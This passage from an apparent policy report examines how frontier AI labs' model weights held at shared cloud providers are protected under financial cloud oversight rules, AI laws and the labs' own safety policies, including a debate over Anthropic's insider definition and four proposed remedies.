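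A certificate such as ISO 27001 shows that a company manages security in an orderly way, but it does not measure how long a skilled intruder would take to copy a model. The NCC Group review is more relevant because it dealt with what Amazon's staff can access, though it is more than three years old and covers Amazon's servers rather than the whole company.

Anthropic says it hires outsiders to simulate attacks on its systems, and these tests may have produced better evidence than it has published. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an external review of its risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report when the report appeared, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Companies also have a good reason to keep some details from thieves. In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of its ten controls without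 identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits on outgoing data are among them.

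## What laws and company commitments require of shared providers

Financial supervisors began to worry about shared cloud companies before most AI labs depended on them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored banks' use of the cloud since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The EU and the UK have since set up this oversight. It covers the largest companies that hold AI labs' weights, but is meant to protect banks and insurers. AI laws and the labs' own policies deal with weights, but they place almost every duty on the lab.

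### Cloud oversight in finance

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial companies must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected these registers to see who depended on whom. The authorities can designate a supplier as critical using what Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as a prescriptive method, which includes four criteria: how badly a failure would disrupt financial services, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

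On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies. The list, which PwC Legal reproduces, includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, the data-centre owner Equinix, and several telecoms and consulting firms. It does not include CoreWeave or SpaceX, which rent machines to leading labs. It also leaves out Okta and every other company that mainly sells sign-in services, though Microsoft sells one such service, Entra.

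A designated company must appoint a legal entity as its contact, pay annual fees and undergo joint examinations, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Its lead overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes to its security or subcontracting. If the company refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, it can face daily fines of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. But it may reject a recommendation and give its reasons. The supervisors' last resort is to make banks suspend or end their use of the service, which might hurt the banks as much as the supplier.

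The UK's critical third parties regime also came into force in January 2025, but it covered no providers for its first 18 months. On 10 July 2026 the Treasury named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. Three regulators began joint oversight of them three days later, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

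The four companies must follow six broad rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the principles that bind financial firms. Their more specific duties, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, are to test how they would cope with severe scenarios, assess themselves, accept reviews by outside experts, and report incidents in stages to both regulators and affected firms. The rules allow three months for a first, interim self-assessment, so each company's was due in October 2026. It is too early to tell whether the regime has made any of the four more secure.

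Public arguments for both regimes were mostly about outages. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that EU regulators were worried about an outage at a supplier that many banks use, and Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cited the cloud outage of October 2025. But the UK's definition of an incident also includes serious harm to the confidentiality of a financial firm's data, so a cloud company that discovered a theft of a bank's records would have to report it even if the theft caused no outage.

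Labs benefit from this oversight only indirectly. Microsoft runs Entra for both banks and labs, so an examiner who pressed it to retire old signing keys on time would make both safer. But if an intruder copied a lab's weights without attacking any bank, the theft might not be a reportable incident under either regime. The overseers would also have no particular reason to ask how many labs' weights the intruder could have reached.

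In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, Morrison Foerster reports. The July list included no company that is mainly an AI developer. Designating an AI developer would bring it under supervision as a supplier to banks, but would not by itself require anyone to protect it from its own suppliers.

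### AI laws and weights stored elsewhere

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose another way, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

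Under the security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer first states which attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders and outsiders without state backing. It then has to protect any unpublished weights. It should keep a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate. This applies equally to copies at Amazon and in the developer's own building.

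A developer must also report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the breach happens inside a cloud company, the developer may not know about it, and the code does not require the cloud company to tell the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code as developers of their own models, not as hosts of other companies' models. The AI Office could in principle request several labs' storage registers and compare them, which would reveal much of their shared exposure, but the code does not call for this.

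California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects weights and responds to incidents. The law sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a copy that a spy made and stored for later.

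New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity. This office would be well suited to studying the labs' common suppliers, though that is not one of its stated duties.

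No general federal law on frontier AI security existed in June 2026, when Anthropic proposed one. Its proposal would treat weight theft as a critical safety incident and license independent evaluators. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts a federal regime at least as strong as its proposal. A narrower federal measure is Section 1513 of the defence act signed in December 2025. Under it, the Pentagon must write security requirements that cover only the AI it buys, including the weights, and apply them to contractors that develop, store or host models.

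| Measure | Weights at a cloud company | Duties of the cloud company | Exposure across labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | No specific protection | Oversight on behalf of financial customers | No review; the registers cover financial companies |
| UK critical third parties regime | No specific protection | Oversight, and incident reports to affected financial firms | No review |
| EU code of practice | Covered, as the developer's responsibility | None as a host | No required review |
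| California's SB 53 | Covered by the developer's published framework | None as a host | No required review |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | None as a host | No required review, though the new office could try |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Covered if the Pentagon buys the model | Possible, through defence contracts | No required review |

### Which attackers the labs plan for

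The labs' policies describe who might steal weights in more detail than the laws do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists weight security as a common element, but the details differ a good deal between companies.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that could help with biological weapons and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind has also argued that one developer's security does much less good if the others fail to match it. For the models it keeps in Google's data centres, the people who run the cloud work for the same parent company, so it can easily justify treating them as insiders. Those people may also hold Anthropic's weights, although they are outsiders to Anthropic.

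OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes types of control, such as restricted access, layered defences and independent audits. It does not commit OpenAI to withstanding particular classes of attacker, so it leaves open whether an engineer at Microsoft or Oracle counts as a threat.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company's main safeguards, known as ASL-3, to make it "highly protected" against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate espionage teams. The policy excluded from this requirement states that targeted Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with comparable skill. A change in May 2025 also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

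### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, compared that promise with Anthropic's use of the cloud. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams. That includes any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because too many companies have similar skills for these three to fit an exception for about ten groups.
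2. Those companies' employees are not Anthropic's insiders, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders does not apply to them.
3. Customers can use Claude in many cloud regions, so its weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
4. A senior executive at a cloud company could give a team physical access to one of those machines and have the records altered to hide it.
5. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights while the model was running.

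He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not think it had been especially reckless. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, another crime that could ruin a company's reputation.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud, without exceptions, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the threat was out of scope because of the May 2025 change. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access, and he doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

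Habryka objected that this reading might count 2,000–3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, when he and others had expected 50–100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. He later said he had assumed the term meant people with that authorisation, and did not know why the policy referred more broadly to access to systems. Under his narrower definition, a data-centre manager without authorisation would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise might cover an attack by that manager after all.

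The technical part of the argument is also unsettled. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which gives staff no way to log in to customers' machines, and to NCC Group's review of it. This weakens the fourth step, because an executive could not order staff to log in. Habryka replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. The attacks on protected memory that researchers published that autumn support his point, although none involved stealing a model from a cloud.

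Habryka also thought that Anthropic's partnership with Microsoft, announced the same day, had made the problem much worse. That was premature, because Claude in Foundry initially ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Claude has since moved onto some of Azure's machines, so the concern is now better founded.

The definition of an insider matters even if no cloud company would ever steal from a customer, because an intruder who takes over a provider's control plane can do much of what its staff can do. If Anthropic's promise does not cover the provider's staff, it is unclear whether it covers a criminal gang that gains the same powers by hacking.

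Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still does not define cloud staff as either insiders or outsiders. The old version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and an officer reviews major deployment contracts for consistency with the policy. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic still included corporate espionage among the attacks it meant to resist, according to rud.is.

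The July policy also suggests that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not count as "threats to each other's model weights". That might eventually resolve the problem of rivals hosting one another's models, including whether Anthropic should fear theft by Google, but it would not protect against someone who had broken into Google.

### Four possible remedies

A cap on market share, like the 50 percent limit proposed for operating systems in 2003, would reduce the overlap most directly. If no cloud company could hold the weights of more than two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, Google might have to turn two of them away. Those labs could end up with smaller providers that have weaker defences, making a theft from at least one lab more likely. Neither DORA nor the UK regime limits market share. Competition authorities have concentrated on making it easier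 to switch providers. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft, which both companies opposed. Easier switching would help a lab leave a careless provider, but it would not stop several labs from choosing the same provider.

Requiring providers to notify affected labs would address a more immediate weakness. In 2023, most victims of the Exchange Online intrusion depended on Microsoft to learn they had been hacked. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that cloud companies be more open about incidents and notify victims better. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires cloud companies to tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents likely to disrupt their service, though a theft of model weights might not disrupt service. A stricter rule could require notice whenever an intruder obtains a signing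 key or another way into a lab's storage, even without proof that the intruder used it.

Such a rule would have drawbacks. An early warning could leak before the provider had fixed the flaw, and labs would start to ignore warnings if they received too many about minor incidents. When the American cybersecurity agency CISA proposed incident-reporting rules for critical infrastructure in 2024, business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce objected that they were too broad, even though the reports would have gone to the government rather than to customers. Voluntary sharing has more support from industry. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging technology companies to share threat intelligence, as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. A provider might still hesitate to disclose its own breach voluntarily.

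Joint exercises would be cheaper and easier to agree on. DORA lets several financial companies test a shared supplier together, and the UK's designated cloud providers must rehearse their response to an incident with some of their financial customers. CISA held an exercise on AI security incidents at a Microsoft office in Virginia in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. A similar exercise could simulate the theft of a provider's signing key and test how quickly each lab could shut off access, replace its encryption keys and check whether anyone had taken its model weights. It would not prevent an intrusion, and the labs might be reluctant to reveal weaknesses to cloud providers that also compete with them.

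An independent audit could test the provider's claims without giving the details to rivals. Under the UK regime, regulators can order expert reviews of a designated cloud company, but an AI lab cannot. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, which is not the same as a test of its security. It requires a full external review of any risk report that covers models past a high capability threshold and leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any risk report, though Anthropic does not have to publish that review.

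Compulsory audits have met more resistance. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits of large developers, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, its successor, does not require them. Even if every lab were audited, the auditors would miss a weakness the labs all shared if each auditor saw only one lab's contracts. To find it, someone would have to examine the provider's internal barriers and know which labs had stored weights behind them.
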